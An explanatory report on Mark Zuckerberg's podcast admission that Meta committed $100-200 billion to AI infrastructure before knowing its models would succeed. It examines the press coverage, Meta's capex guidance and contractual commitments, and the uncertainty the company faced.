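# Zuckerberg's admission that Meta committed to its AI infrastructure without knowing it would pay off

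## What Zuckerberg said and when

In an episode of the podcast *Cheeky Pint* released on 12 October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, recalled that his company had prepared to spend $100 billion or $200 billion on artificial intelligence before anyone there knew whether the effort would succeed. The decision he was describing dates from the end of 2025. John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe, hosts the podcast, and the other guest was Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. The episode, *Muse Wonder* (2026), shares its name with a model Meta launched the same day, the first from Wang's lab that Meta considers close to the best anyone has.

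Zuckerberg makes the remark in a short clip that opens the episode. He says that at the end of the previous year he and his colleagues were "quite excited about the progress", and adds, "We haven't seen the models yet." They were about to "write this check for like, I don't know, like $100 billion, $200 billion", so he asked, "Alex, are you sure this is going to work?" The clip cuts off in the middle of his next sentence. The full conversation runs to more than two hours, and one chapter is titled "Betting $100B".

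Wang could offer no assurance, only a "vibe report" on where the team was heading, according to Bloomberg's report of the episode, which NDTV ran as *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*. Zuckerberg called the sum "obscenely large" and said it was "not clear at all that it was going to work". He said every discussion of the money came round to the same joke, that they hoped it would all turn out well. Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*, also quotes him on decisions of this size in general. He said they come "long before there's proof points" and called this "the opposite of Lean Startup", an approach in which businesses test a cheap, rough version of a product on customers before putting serious money into it.

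Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, was blunter. Wang said that when Meta's executives met in Hawaii at the end of 2025, Li "pulled me aside many times". *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) gives the fullest version of what he remembers. Li told him that if the thing did not work, it would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta would be fine if the model was good, but otherwise the outcome would be "really, really, really bad". Zuckerberg said on the podcast that he thought Li had scared Wang a little. In the words Wang attributes to her, though, Li does not argue against the spending. She tells the head of the lab what depends on him, which is reasonable for a finance chief who expects the plan to go ahead.

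Zuckerberg made two other similar remarks, both about Muse, the product that the models were to run. Muse is a personal AI agent that shops, books tickets and makes appointments for its user, and Meta launched it in the US on 8 September 2026. He had not been sure how consumers would take to it, NDTV reported, and the "median expectation" was that Meta would have to rework it a bit. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, quotes him as saying that Meta built capacity for inference, the running of a finished model for its users, "ahead of knowing that the product was going to be ready". These doubts differ from the one he put to Wang, because a company can have a good model and an unpopular product.

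### Meta, Llama and the new lab

Meta makes its money from advertising, which pays for the AI build-out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out space in their data centers to other companies, so they have paying customers for new machines whether or not their own AI products do well. Meta had no established business of that sort when it made the decision, as Wallace points out, though Zuckerberg confirmed in the summer of 2026 that it was planning one. Investors were worried about how Meta used its money rather than about its sales. Revenue rose 28% to $60.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*.

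A few terms help explain that worry. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly AI chips in data centers, that a company uses to train and run its models. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings; Meta's figure also includes principal payments on finance leases, which are rental contracts similar to buying on credit. Guidance is a company's published, nonbinding forecast of its own figures, which it can revise. Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. Meta assumes five and a half years for most of its servers, so a $55,000 server reduces profit by $10,000 a year. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex, so it falls by the full $55,000 as soon as Meta pays the bill. Heavy spending on data centers can therefore sharply reduce a company's free cash flow while its profit still looks respectable.

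Meta's spending in late 2025 followed the failure of Llama 4, a language model it released that April to a lukewarm reception. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, explained what went wrong to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. A lab normally has some people improving the current model while others explore quite different approaches for later ones. Meta had put every promising idea into Llama 3, which did well, and Bosworth said nobody noticed that this left none for later models. Competitors had kept exploring, and by the time of Llama 4, Meta was behind on reasoning (training models to work through a problem in steps before they answer) and mixture of experts (a design that makes a large model cheaper to run by using only part of it at any moment).

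Bosworth called the result a "pretty public disappointment". He said Zuckerberg had until then treated AI as one of Meta's many bets, but afterwards treated it as the foundation of the whole company and pursued researchers and compute himself. This account is convenient for a chief technology officer, since it blames a gap in planning and no one in particular, but it fits what Zuckerberg did next.

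Zuckerberg and Wang had known each other slightly for some years. They spoke about once every six months, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s 29-Year-Old AI Chief*, and Meta was a customer of Wang's company, Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI developers. In April 2025 Zuckerberg messaged Wang on WhatsApp to ask for a call, which Zuckerberg remembers lasting about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Witman reports that its first two principles were that a lab needs a small number of very able people and that Meta should be willing to start from scratch. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Wang moved to Meta to lead its new AI organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL).

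Wang then hired quickly from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. In Observer's *Meta Didn’t Win Top A.I. Talent With Cash Alone* (2026), Wang disputes that money was what drew them and credits small teams, a lot of compute for each researcher and a readiness to back ambitious ideas. If he is right, compute helped Meta recruit, which gave the company a reason to buy it before the recruits had produced anything. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 after shaping its AI strategy for more than a decade, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that Wang was "young" and "inexperienced".

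When Zuckerberg asked, "Are you sure this is going to work?", Wang had been in the job for about half a year. His team members were still largely new to one another and the previous model had flopped, so Zuckerberg had reason to ask.

### From the podcast to the headlines

Zuckerberg gave a range in one offhand sentence, and most editors used the top figure. NDTV put $200 billion in its headline, as did La República's *Zuckerberg admite que Meta no tenía certeza sobre su apuesta* (2026), a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story, and Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg reveals uncertainty behind Meta’s $200 billion AI push*. The podcast's producers used the bottom figure, with "$100B" in their title and a capex commitment of "$100B+" in their episode summary.

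Neither number is reliable. Witman rightly calls the figure off the cuff. Zuckerberg prefaced it with "I don't know" and doubled the amount before finishing the phrase. He also gave no period in that passage, so the sum might mean one year's budget or the cost of a program that runs to the end of the decade. Meta's 2026 capex guidance of $130 billion to $145 billion falls inside his range, so he may have had the coming year in mind.

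"We're going to write this check" refers to money that Meta had yet to pay at the end of 2025. Dina's headline is therefore wrong to describe $200 billion as "spent" at that point, since the company's capex for all of 2025 was $72.2 billion. Dina is more careful in the article itself, writing that Meta "committed" as much as $200 billion and that the figure is Zuckerberg's own, which investors cannot check in a filing.

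Most of the press used the word "committed", which is also ambiguous. It can mean that Meta had planned the spending, had signed contracts for it, or had already spent the money. The difference matters because a company can cut a plan at its next board meeting but has to pay to get out of a contract. The first meaning best fits the wording of the clip, though some contracts may well have been signed by then. *Zuckerberg Akui Meta Siapkan USD 200 Miliar* (2026), an Indonesian report from Jawa Pos, comes closer to that meaning than most of the English reports because it describes Meta as "considering" an investment of up to $200 billion.

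In Bloomberg's opening sentence, as NDTV carried it, Zuckerberg says that Meta "had to commit to spending hundreds of billions of dollars last year". "Last year" could refer to the commitment or the spending. Only the first reading makes sense, and even then "hundreds of billions" fits only the top of Zuckerberg's range. According to the same sentence, Meta acted before it "had any idea" whether its products would succeed, which overstates its uncertainty. Zuckerberg said they were excited about the progress, a detail that the Bloomberg quotation leaves out, and Jawa Pos reported Wang as saying that the research gave grounds for optimism but guaranteed nothing.

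The story had changed further by the time it appeared in Infobae's *Directora financiera de Meta advierte sobre el futuro de la empresa* (2026), a week after the podcast. The Spanish-language article, citing Bloomberg, says Meta committed hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025 alone. Its headline quotes Li as warning that things will go badly if Muse does not work, and its first paragraph says the company's future depends on Muse Wonder. Further down, it correctly quotes Wang, who said that the conversations took place in Hawaii at the end of the previous year and that Li said "this", without naming a product. Muse Wonder came out some ten months later, so the article presents a warning Li gave before the result was known as a judgment on a model already on sale.

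Dina makes a milder version of the same mistake by presenting events out of order. The article says that Zuckerberg's candor "arrived in stages": in April 2026 he called the timing of returns a very technical question, and in July he told staff that work on AI agents had not sped up as he expected. Li's warnings appear between the two, as if she had given them in the spring, but she gave them several months before either statement.

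Feeley also appears to have misunderstood Zuckerberg's figure of $15 billion a gigawatt (very large data centers are usually measured by their electric power, in gigawatts). Feeley took it as the price of building a data center and calculated yearly depreciation from it. In Wallace's account of the same conversation, Zuckerberg put construction at $50 billion to $60 billion a gigawatt, and the $15 billion was the cost of operating the site for a year. If Wallace is right, Feeley's depreciation figures are too low by a factor of more than three.

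All of these accounts correctly convey that Meta went ahead without knowing whether the spending would pay off, but their errors misdate Zuckerberg's doubt. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that in October 2026 he was losing faith in investments Meta had already made. Bloomberg's own report notes that he has repeatedly said the bets will pay off, and he was speaking on the day he launched the model that was supposed to prove it.

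### How good the evidence is

The story is a recollection, about ten months old, of conversations that nobody is known to have recorded. Quotations vary slightly even for the podcast, which anyone can replay. The transcript has "Alex, are you sure this is going to work?" and Bloomberg has "You sure this is going to work?" If the wording varies when there is a recording, the lines Wang attributes to Li from a retreat in Hawaii can hardly be exact. They are his summary of her message, with her emphasis or perhaps his own. He says Li repeated herself on several occasions, which makes the gist more believable than any particular sentence.

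The timing matters because Zuckerberg and Wang told the story while celebrating the first big result of their own decision. If the models had turned out badly, they probably would not have spent two hours reminiscing about the decision over Guinness. People mostly share their doubts about a gamble when they think they have won it, and a bigger risk makes a better story. Muse Wonder may not have earned the celebration. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #191*, soon judged it to have been "oversold".

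The setting also made it unlikely that anyone would press Zuckerberg or Wang. Collison had interviewed Zuckerberg before, at Stripe's own conference, and Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg* begins by introducing him as someone who had "already invented the future more than once". Wang was speaking in front of Zuckerberg, who is his boss. In an exchange in Infobae's *Alexandr Wang, director de Meta AI, detalla cómo Mark Zuckerberg hace cambios* (2026), Wang said he was baffled at first by Zuckerberg's willingness to make enormous bets, and Zuckerberg answered that he was flattered. Among founders who admire boldness, admitting to a bet without proof is close to a boast. Both men therefore had some reason to make the uncertainty sound larger than it felt at the time.

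Meta's shareholders were already uneasy when Zuckerberg made the remark. The shares had fallen 8% after the previous quarter's results, which included the lowest free cash flow in years, and the next results were due on 21 October, nine days after the episode. Telling investors that he had approved a sum of this size on a vibe report went against his interest, which makes the remark more likely to be broadly true.

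The account also fits facts that do not depend on anyone's memory. The lab was about six months old at the end of 2025. In July 2026, more than half a year after the Hawaii meeting, Kantrowitz wrote that Meta had struggled to build a frontier model of its own, and Bosworth said it was renting models from some of its competitors. Muse Wonder arrived in October. Zuckerberg therefore could not have seen a finished frontier model from his own lab when he asked Wang his question. Meta's capex guidance for 2026 is also close to double what it spent in 2025, which supports the scale he was describing even if his number was imprecise.

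The claim that Meta went ahead before it had the models is therefore well supported. How worried its executives were is much less certain. The only evidence of Li's state of mind is Wang's account and Zuckerberg's teasing.

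## What Meta had committed to spend

Meta's accounts show roughly how much money was at stake when Zuckerberg asked Wang his question, and how much of it the company could still have decided not to spend. The three meanings of "committed" are also stages. Meta plans its spending, then signs contracts, then pays, and the decision gets harder to undo at each step.

Meta publishes its planned capital spending for the year as its capex guidance. Its contracts include noncancelable orders for chips, leases on data centers and deals to rent cloud computing capacity from other companies. Meta must pay for these whether or not it still needs them. Once it has paid, it can only use what it bought or try to sell it. The same server can appear in the guidance in January, among the contracts in March and in capex in July, so adding the three totals would count it three times.

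### The guidance for 2026

In October 2025, Meta forecast "notably larger" capital expenses for the following year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Forecasts Bigger Capital Costs Next Year*. Zuckerberg told analysts at the time that in the worst case Meta would slow new construction for a while. That would mean cutting planned spending, which is the least expensive kind of commitment to break.

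On 28 January 2026, Meta (2026) reported capital expenditure of $72.22 billion for 2025 and gave its first figure for 2026, a forecast of $115 billion to $135 billion. It has since changed that range three times.

| Results published in 2026 | Capex in the quarter just ended | Guidance for 2026 capex |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | $22.14 billion | $115–135 billion |
| 29 April | $19.84 billion | $125–145 billion |
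| 29 July | $31.08 billion | $130–145 billion |
| 21 October | $34.91 billion | $135–145 billion |

Meta raised the bottom of the range each time, by $20 billion in total, but raised the top only in April. Higher component costs were one reason for the April increase, according to S&P Global's *Meta postQ snapshot* (2026), so some of the extra money went on higher prices for the same equipment. The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026) makes the October change sound bigger than it was. The top of the range had not changed for six months, and Meta's release (2026) described the range as "narrowed".

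Meta's capex for the first three quarters of 2026 was $85.83 billion, so it has to spend between $49.2 billion and $59.2 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its guidance. Even the lower figure would be 41% more than it spent in the third quarter and about two-thirds of what it spent in all of 2025. The market commentary in Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains After CFO Warns “Significant Investment” Will Raise* (2026) mentions only $59 billion, the top of that range.

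Fourth-quarter capex looks so large partly because capex in the earlier quarters was low. S&P Global attributed the low first-quarter figure to timing rather than a cut in spending. *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*, in The Straits Times, reported that third-quarter capex was well below the $41 billion investors expected. Some fourth-quarter spending could likewise be delayed until 2027. If it isn't, Meta's capex for 2026 will be 87% to 101% higher than in 2025.

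Meta's July guidance of $165 billion to $169 billion for 2026 was for total expenses, but Sharma and Kyal (2026) report it as raised capex guidance in their research note, *Meta postQ*. This overstates planned capex by $24 billion to $35 billion. The two forecasts appear a few lines apart in the July release (Meta, 2026), which may explain the slip. The note also reports that analysts raised their capex forecasts by only 1.9% after the results, a clue that its guidance figure is wrong.

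Meta's forecast for total expenses includes salaries, legal charges, cloud rental and the year's depreciation on equipment it owns. In October Meta raised that forecast to between $175 billion and $179 billion because of a $9.9 billion legal charge unrelated to data centers. The capex forecast leaves out the cloud capacity that Meta rents, so it understates what the company spends on compute.

### Contracts and leases

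Meta's signed contracts total far more than the guidance, and the totals have grown faster. Meta reports them in two groups. The first is noncancelable contracts, mostly for cloud capacity, servers, networks, data centers and consumer hardware such as headsets. The second is leases that have not yet begun, mainly on data centers.

| Date | Noncancelable contracts | Leases not yet begun | Together |
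|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $131 billion | $104 billion | $235 billion |
| 31 March 2026 | $238 billion | $183 billion | $421 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $349 billion | $279 billion | $628 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $455 billion | $356 billion | $810 billion |

The December contract figure comes from Meta's annual report, and the December lease figure comes from Particle.news' *Microsoft and Meta Add Nearly $50 Billion Each in Future Data-Center Leases*, which summarizes a Bloomberg analysis. The March figures come from *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in Meta's first-quarter filing. BTW Media took the June figures from Meta's next filing. The September figures are Bloomberg's, as reported by the Ukrainian business site Delo.ua in *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту*. The $825 billion in that headline also includes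 a conditional obligation of $14.7 billion.

The $810 billion is money Meta has committed to pay, not money it has already spent or borrowed. A company often signs a lease while the data center is still being built, and the payments do not count as a liability on its balance sheet until it takes over the space. Meta's leases of this kind start at various dates up to 2036 and run for as long as 30 years. BTW Media reports that in July 2026 alone Meta signed about $68 billion of these leases, with terms of 18 to 20 years. Spread evenly, that comes to between $3.4 billion and $3.8 billion a year, which is modest next to Meta's capex, but the payments will continue into the 2040s.

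Little of this rent has appeared in Meta's capex figures so far. The only part Meta counts as capex is the principal on finance leases, which made up $2.5 billion of its $72.2 billion in capex in 2025. It records cloud rental as an expense. Much of the $810 billion will therefore be in addition to Meta's forecast capex.

The contracts also vary in how firmly they bind Meta. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a deal that is only partly firm. Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out AI data centers, will provide $12 billion of capacity reserved for Meta from early 2027. Meta also promised to buy up to $15 billion of capacity that Nebius is building for other customers, but this commitment looks very much like the conditional obligation in Meta's filing, which shrinks if the provider finds other buyers.

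Meta has agreements of three to 25 years to buy clean and renewable energy that set no minimum volume, so its bill depends on how much it buys. By contrast, Meta had to set aside $5 billion under one multi-year purchase agreement, and it cannot use that money for anything else until it has met its obligation.

The March filing gives a rough idea of how much of the 2026 plan Meta could have cancelled. The company had spent $19.84 billion by then, which left between $105 billion and $125 billion of capex under its April guidance. It owed $42.25 billion under noncancelable contracts during the rest of the year. Some of that was cloud rent, which is not capex, so firm contracts covered at most 40% of the remaining capex. In April Meta signed another $24 billion of contracts spread over several years.

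On paper, Meta could still have dropped more than half of its remaining capex for the year at the end of March. In practice it had less freedom, because stopping work on a half-finished data center wastes much of the money already spent on it, but it was not locked into the whole plan.

At the end of March, Meta had $238 billion in noncancelable contracts, of which about $148 billion was due in 2028 or later. Meta will owe that money even though nobody can say how much compute it will need in those years.

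### Which sum Zuckerberg meant

Zuckerberg's "$100 billion, $200 billion" referred to money Meta had not yet spent, so the relevant figures for comparison are its contracts and planned spending.

Zuckerberg's range more likely refers to new contracts than to those on Meta's books at the end of 2025, because he was describing a decision still to come. Meta's noncancelable contracts and leases rose by about $185 billion between the end of December 2025 and the end of March 2026, which is close to his upper figure. The 2025 totals for noncancelable contracts and for leases each fall within his range, but together they exceed it.

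Zuckerberg most likely meant the capex budget for 2026. Companies settle their budgets around the end of the year, and by 28 January Meta was forecasting $115 billion to $135 billion, well within his range. A chief executive also approves a budget as a single sum, whereas contracts are agreed one at a time. If he did mean the budget, the $200 billion in many headlines is at least $65 billion more than the plan Meta published a few weeks later.

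By the end of 2025 Meta had already signed about $235 billion of contracts and leases. It had added nearly $50 billion of data center leases in its latest quarter alone, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026), and that was the quarter of the Hawaii meeting. So when Zuckerberg, by his and Wang's account, asked Wang whether it was going to work, Meta was already obligated to pay much of the bill. Not all of this spending depended on Wang, since the advertising business also uses the data centers and some of the contracts were for headsets and glasses.

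Meta kept signing contracts while it was still finding out whether its lab could build a frontier model. It added more than two-thirds of the $810 billion in the nine months after the Hawaii meeting, and all of it was in place before Muse Wonder came out on 12 October. Meta's executives did know more by then, having released smaller models and seen early versions of larger ones.

### Sites first, chips later

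The money buys land, a power supply, buildings with cooling equipment, networking equipment, and the servers that hold the AI chips. Some of these take much longer to obtain than others, and some last much longer. A large site may need a new substation and a place in the queue for a grid connection, and if a company waits until it is sure of demand, its competitors may have taken the available power. Servers can come much later, once there is a building to put them in.

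In July 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, would be a one-gigawatt cluster, a group of machines that can work together on training a model, and that it would come online in 2026. Meta put some of the servers in weatherproof tents rather than wait for permanent buildings. It also arranged for gas-fired power plants near the site so that it would not depend entirely on the grid. All of this was under way before the conversation in Hawaii.

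Zuckerberg estimated that building a gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Deccan Chronicle cites a lower capital cost from the autumn of 2025, more than $40 billion. By his estimate, one site the size of Prometheus would cost more than a third of Meta's capital spending for 2026, and his check would have paid for roughly two to four such sites.

In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li said the company wants as much capacity as it can get for 2026 and 2027, because it is short of compute even for its existing apps. For 2028 and later, it is securing land and power now but putting off the decision to buy chips and other expensive items. "We'll have turned over a lot of cards by then," she said.

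This makes sense because an 18-year lease on a building will outlast three generations of servers, which last five and a half years each. Chips ordered two years early may be outdated by the time the building is ready. If a company secures a site early and turns out not to need it, it can hold off on installing servers, which are a large part of the cost. Li had described the same approach before the Hawaii meeting. In Computer Weekly's *Trump administration’s One Big Beautiful Bill Act promises to fill Meta’s coffers*, which covers the October 2025 results, she talks of preparing sites so that Meta can add capacity quickly when it needs to, and of partnerships that give it "option value".

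An option usually costs much less than the thing itself, but these options are expensive. Meta has to pay rent on a leased building even if it never installs a server there. BTW Media adds that a building suited to one generation of hardware may need costly changes for the next, since newer servers can produce more heat and need different networks. The flexibility Li describes also applies mainly to machines Meta would buy, and doesn't help with the cloud capacity it has already agreed to rent for years ahead.

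### What Meta has said about 2027

Meta has given no capex figure for 2027. When an analyst asked in July about public comments on doubling capacity that year, Li declined to give one and said planning remained "highly dynamic". Meta said in its October release that it was still working on its 2027 budget and capacity plans and expected "to continue investing aggressively". It was less vague a year earlier, when it told investors that the coming increase would be notably larger.

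On the October call Li said that expanding Muse's user base "will require significant investment" and that the total cost of serving its users would rise. In the next sentence she forecast that Meta would make its use of compute more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Both statements can be true if Muse usage grows enough to outweigh the savings. Freedom Bunker took the first to mean much more capex in 2027 and beyond. That may well be right, but Li did not say so, and neither statement set a budget.

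Before the results, professional fund managers were assuming Meta would spend about $50 billion more in 2027 than analysts had publicly forecast, according to Freedom Bunker. Meta's own guidance supports a high estimate. If it spends what it has forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 and then keeps up that pace, its capex for 2027 will be between $197 billion and $237 billion. Quarterly capex is too uneven for this to be a proper forecast, and Meta could still slow down. If it follows the same calendar as last time, it will publish its first range for 2027 at the end of January.

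## What was uncertain when the decision was made

"Are you sure this is going to work?" can mean several things, and most retellings of Zuckerberg's question run them together. At the end of 2025 Meta did not know:

1. whether its new lab would build good models;
2. whether people would want the products Meta made with them;
3. whether those products would bring in more money than they cost;
4. when the demand would arrive.

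A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the next. Meta could build an excellent model and put it in an agent that people don't trust with their credit cards. The agent could be popular and still lose money, because Meta pays for compute every time someone uses it. Meta could also be right about all of this but three years early, in which case its first servers would be more than halfway through their useful lives before the investment began to pay off.

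Zuckerberg and Wang talked mainly about the models. Zuckerberg also admitted to doubts about how people would take to Muse, and his remark about building inference capacity before the product was ready concerns timing. Revenue comes up mostly in Li's remarks. Witman quotes Wang as saying Li told him that "this model has to work" and that if it was good, "it's all good". Taken literally, her remark leaves out the other three unknowns, since a good model still needs customers, a price that covers its costs and demand that arrives in time. But she was talking to the head of the lab, who could do more about the model than about what people would pay.

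### Whether the models would be good

Training a frontier model takes several months. Wang describes the stages in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of his interview with the podcaster David Senra. The lab first builds its technical systems and prepares the data. In pretraining, the model then learns from a huge amount of material, mostly by predicting the next piece of text. In post-training, the lab teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and finish tasks. The lab also has to build separate systems for post-training.

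Labs don't go straight to the largest model they can afford, because a big run ties up a great many expensive machines. They try ideas on small models first and move the promising ones up in size. This works because a model's average error in predicting text tends to fall along a smooth curve as the compute for training grows. A common way to write the curve is

L = E + A × C^(−b)

where L is the average error, C is the compute, and E is the error that no amount of compute will remove. Researchers estimate E, A and b from a series of small runs and then extend the curve to sizes they have not tried. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the error by about 11%.

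But customers care whether a model can complete a task such as booking the right flight, and the curve predicts that much less well than it predicts average error. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model has to get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it finishes the task about 12% of the time. At 99%, it finishes about 82% of the time. A modest, steady improvement in the model would turn a useless agent into a fairly good one, and anyone who tested only the smaller model might have concluded that it could not do the job at all.

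This is one reason why new behavior seems to appear as models grow. Researchers disagree about how sudden such changes really are, since some of the jumps disappear under scoring that gives credit for partly finished tasks. Someone planning a budget still has to predict how many tasks the agent will finish, because that is what customers notice. If the lab expects 99% success on each step and gets 97%, the agent finishes 54% of its tasks instead of 82%, so a two-point error in the forecast for each step becomes a 28-point error in the completion rate.

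Some problems also appear only in large runs. Training can become unstable, or a post-training method that worked on a small model may do little for a big one. Wang compares the research to digging for diamonds rather than building a skyscraper. A few discoveries account for most of the value, and a lab can't schedule them.

Even a model that performs as well as its lab forecast may disappoint, because competitors' models improve while it is being trained. *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market* (Peers) cites a March 2026 *New York Times* report that Meta had delayed releasing its new models because they performed worse than rivals' models. Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's lab, came out on 8 April. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as competitive with the leading models in the test results Meta published.

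Muse Wonder, which followed in October, is larger than the Spark models and costs more to run. The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026) reports that Wang's team has already begun work on even larger models. When Zuckerberg asked his question, Meta was still more than three months from releasing the first model in this series. He had to rely on early research results and the opinion of the people producing them.

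### Why the money came first

Zuckerberg could have waited a few months for Muse Spark, or until October for Muse Wonder, but a data center takes longer to build than a model takes to train. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), held on 28 January, Li said that a lot of the capex planned for 2026 would pay for capacity that "doesn't come online until 2027 or beyond". Meta would therefore pay for those machines at least most of a year before using them, and much earlier than that for some sites.

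If a site takes 18 months from the decision to the first working servers, Meta could use it from June 2027 by deciding in December 2025. Waiting for Muse Wonder would delay that to April 2028. Meta would know more about its lab by then, but it would have ten fewer months in which it could earn money from the capacity or use it for research.

Waiting to see Muse Wonder would also have resolved only some of the uncertainty. Much of the 2026 budget was for machines that would start up in 2027, too late to train a model released in October 2026. Those machines were for training and running Muse Wonder's successors. Zuckerberg would have learned from Muse Wonder that his lab could build one good model, but not that the next ones would be good. Meta had already followed the success of Llama 3 with the disappointing Llama 4. And some of the later models couldn't be trained without the new machines,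 so he couldn't have seen them before committing to the spending.

This argument is weaker for rented capacity. Li said on the same call that cloud providers sometimes have machines they can supply quickly, and that Meta had been signing cloud deals to ease its shortage in 2026. In principle, Meta could have waited for its models and then rented what it needed. Li's reasons for building anyway were that Meta can tailor its own data centers to its work, run them more efficiently and be sure of having them for the long term. A company that waits also risks finding that other AI developers have already rented the available capacity. So Meta had to commit the money for its own 2027 sites before it had the models, but this was not true of all its infrastructure spending.

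### Odds that nobody could calculate

The economist Frank Knight described a problem very like Zuckerberg's in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He sorts judgments of probability into three types. A gambler can calculate the odds of throwing a six from the shape of the die. An insurer can't calculate the odds that a building will burn, but can count how many similar buildings burned in the past. Often there are no similar cases to count, and a person can only make what Knight calls an estimate. Knight calls uncertainty that people can measure "risk" and keeps the word "uncertainty" for the kind they can't.

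His example of an estimate is a manufacturer deciding whether to make "a large commitment in increasing the capacity of his works". The manufacturer calculates what he can, but the case is "so entirely unique" that he can't work out his chance of being wrong from the records of other factories. A firm that knows its odds and makes many similar bets can treat the losses as a regular cost, as an insurer does. But Meta had one new lab, and very few companies had ever tried to catch up with the leading AI developers.

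Part of Meta's budget came much closer to Knight's risk. Li explained on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) that the company ranks proposed projects for its advertising and recommendation systems by expected return, funds the ones that look profitable and then tracks their results. In late 2025, for example, it doubled the number of chips used to train a model that ranks ads. Together with a change in the model's design, this raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5%. Meta runs many such projects, so it has past results from which to estimate the odds for new ones. Li said on the follow-up call that even here, the return on a single project is easier to measure than the combined return on all of them.

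Meta's capex guidance for 2026 covered both kinds of spending, and Li gave no split between them. The "vibe report" was plainly an estimate about the lab, but it had some basis. Knight says that the difference between his second and third types is a matter of degree, since hardly any case is without some basis for comparison. Wang's team presumably had results from small models and could extrapolate from them, but it had no record to show how often a six-month-old lab turns such results into a frontier model.

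Knight also noticed that people in this position estimate what will happen, and then estimate how far to trust that estimate. He thought that what they do depends as much on the second estimate as on the first. When Zuckerberg asked "Are you sure?", he was asking for the second. He already knew that Wang was hopeful, and he wanted to know how far to trust that hope.

According to Knight, businesspeople often answer that question by looking at how often the person has been right about similar problems, rather than at the problem itself. That would have helped Zuckerberg only a little. Wang had built Scale AI but had never run a lab that trained frontier models, so Zuckerberg had no earlier forecasts from him to check. He relied on his own judgment of Wang's judgment, with little evidence for either.

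None of this means that anyone at Meta expected to fail. The podcast remark that it was "not clear at all" that the spending would work doesn't mean that it probably wouldn't. Knight gives the example of a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each. If he has to bet, he will treat the chances as equal. He has no grounds for calling red unlikely, because he doesn't know that most of the balls are black.

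Zuckerberg and Wang describe a decision made without knowing the odds, more than one made against bad odds. The few hints available suggest the odds looked favorable, since Zuckerberg says they were excited by the progress and he did go ahead. Li's warnings don't contradict this, because in Wang's account she described how bad a failure would be, not how likely it was.

### Whether people would want an agent

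Muse did not exist at the end of 2025, so the doubts about it came after the question to Wang. The lab had a general aim, which Wang and several colleagues had helped Zuckerberg set out in a June 2025 memo about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that would improve ordinary people's daily lives. Wang told Senra, in 虎嗅网's translation, that the team built its first prototype in a week or two in February 2026. By then Meta had published capex guidance of at least $115 billion for 2026.

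The impetus came from OpenClaw, a personal agent that Meta did not make, which caught on at the start of 2026. Wang's colleague Nat Friedman became an avid user. He told it he wanted to drink more water, and it watched him through his cameras and praised him when he did. Wang tried it too, and for several weeks the two spent nearly all their free time with their agents. In the transcript that Cheeky Pint published, Zuckerberg says he had OpenClaw coaching him in mixed martial arts before Muse worked.

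Wang treated Friedman's enthusiasm as a strong signal because Friedman had been early to several products that later did well. But the enthusiasm came from a few technology executives, who are very different from typical users. Zuckerberg made a similar point on Meta's call with investors on 29 July. He said agents had become popular first among programmers, who are willing to spend time making them work, whereas a product for billions of people has to work straight away.

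In the seven months after the prototype, Meta's team listed more than a hundred things Muse should be able to do, then tested and trained it on each. The "median expectation" that Zuckerberg mentioned on the podcast was that Muse would need some more work after launch, as most new products do. By "median" he meant that Muse was about as likely to do better than this as to do worse. After seven months of that work, his expectation sounds sensible rather than gloomy.

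He sounded less comfortable in July, about two months before the launch. IBTimes UK's *'Not What We Expected'* (2026) quotes him from a staff meeting recording that Reuters obtained. He told employees that agent development "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over "at least the last four months". He added that the company's recent reorganization, which followed large job cuts, was "not clean".

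The article takes this as an admission that Meta's AI plans were "stalling", which is too strong, because work that hasn't accelerated may still be progressing at the same pace. The quoted sentence also leaves it unclear which agents he meant. He may have meant the ones Meta was building for its users, as IBTimes UK interprets it, or, since he was also explaining a reorganization, the ones that were supposed to help a smaller staff get more done. The first reading fits Wang's account quite well, because in those same months his team was struggling with unreliable models and a poor user experience.

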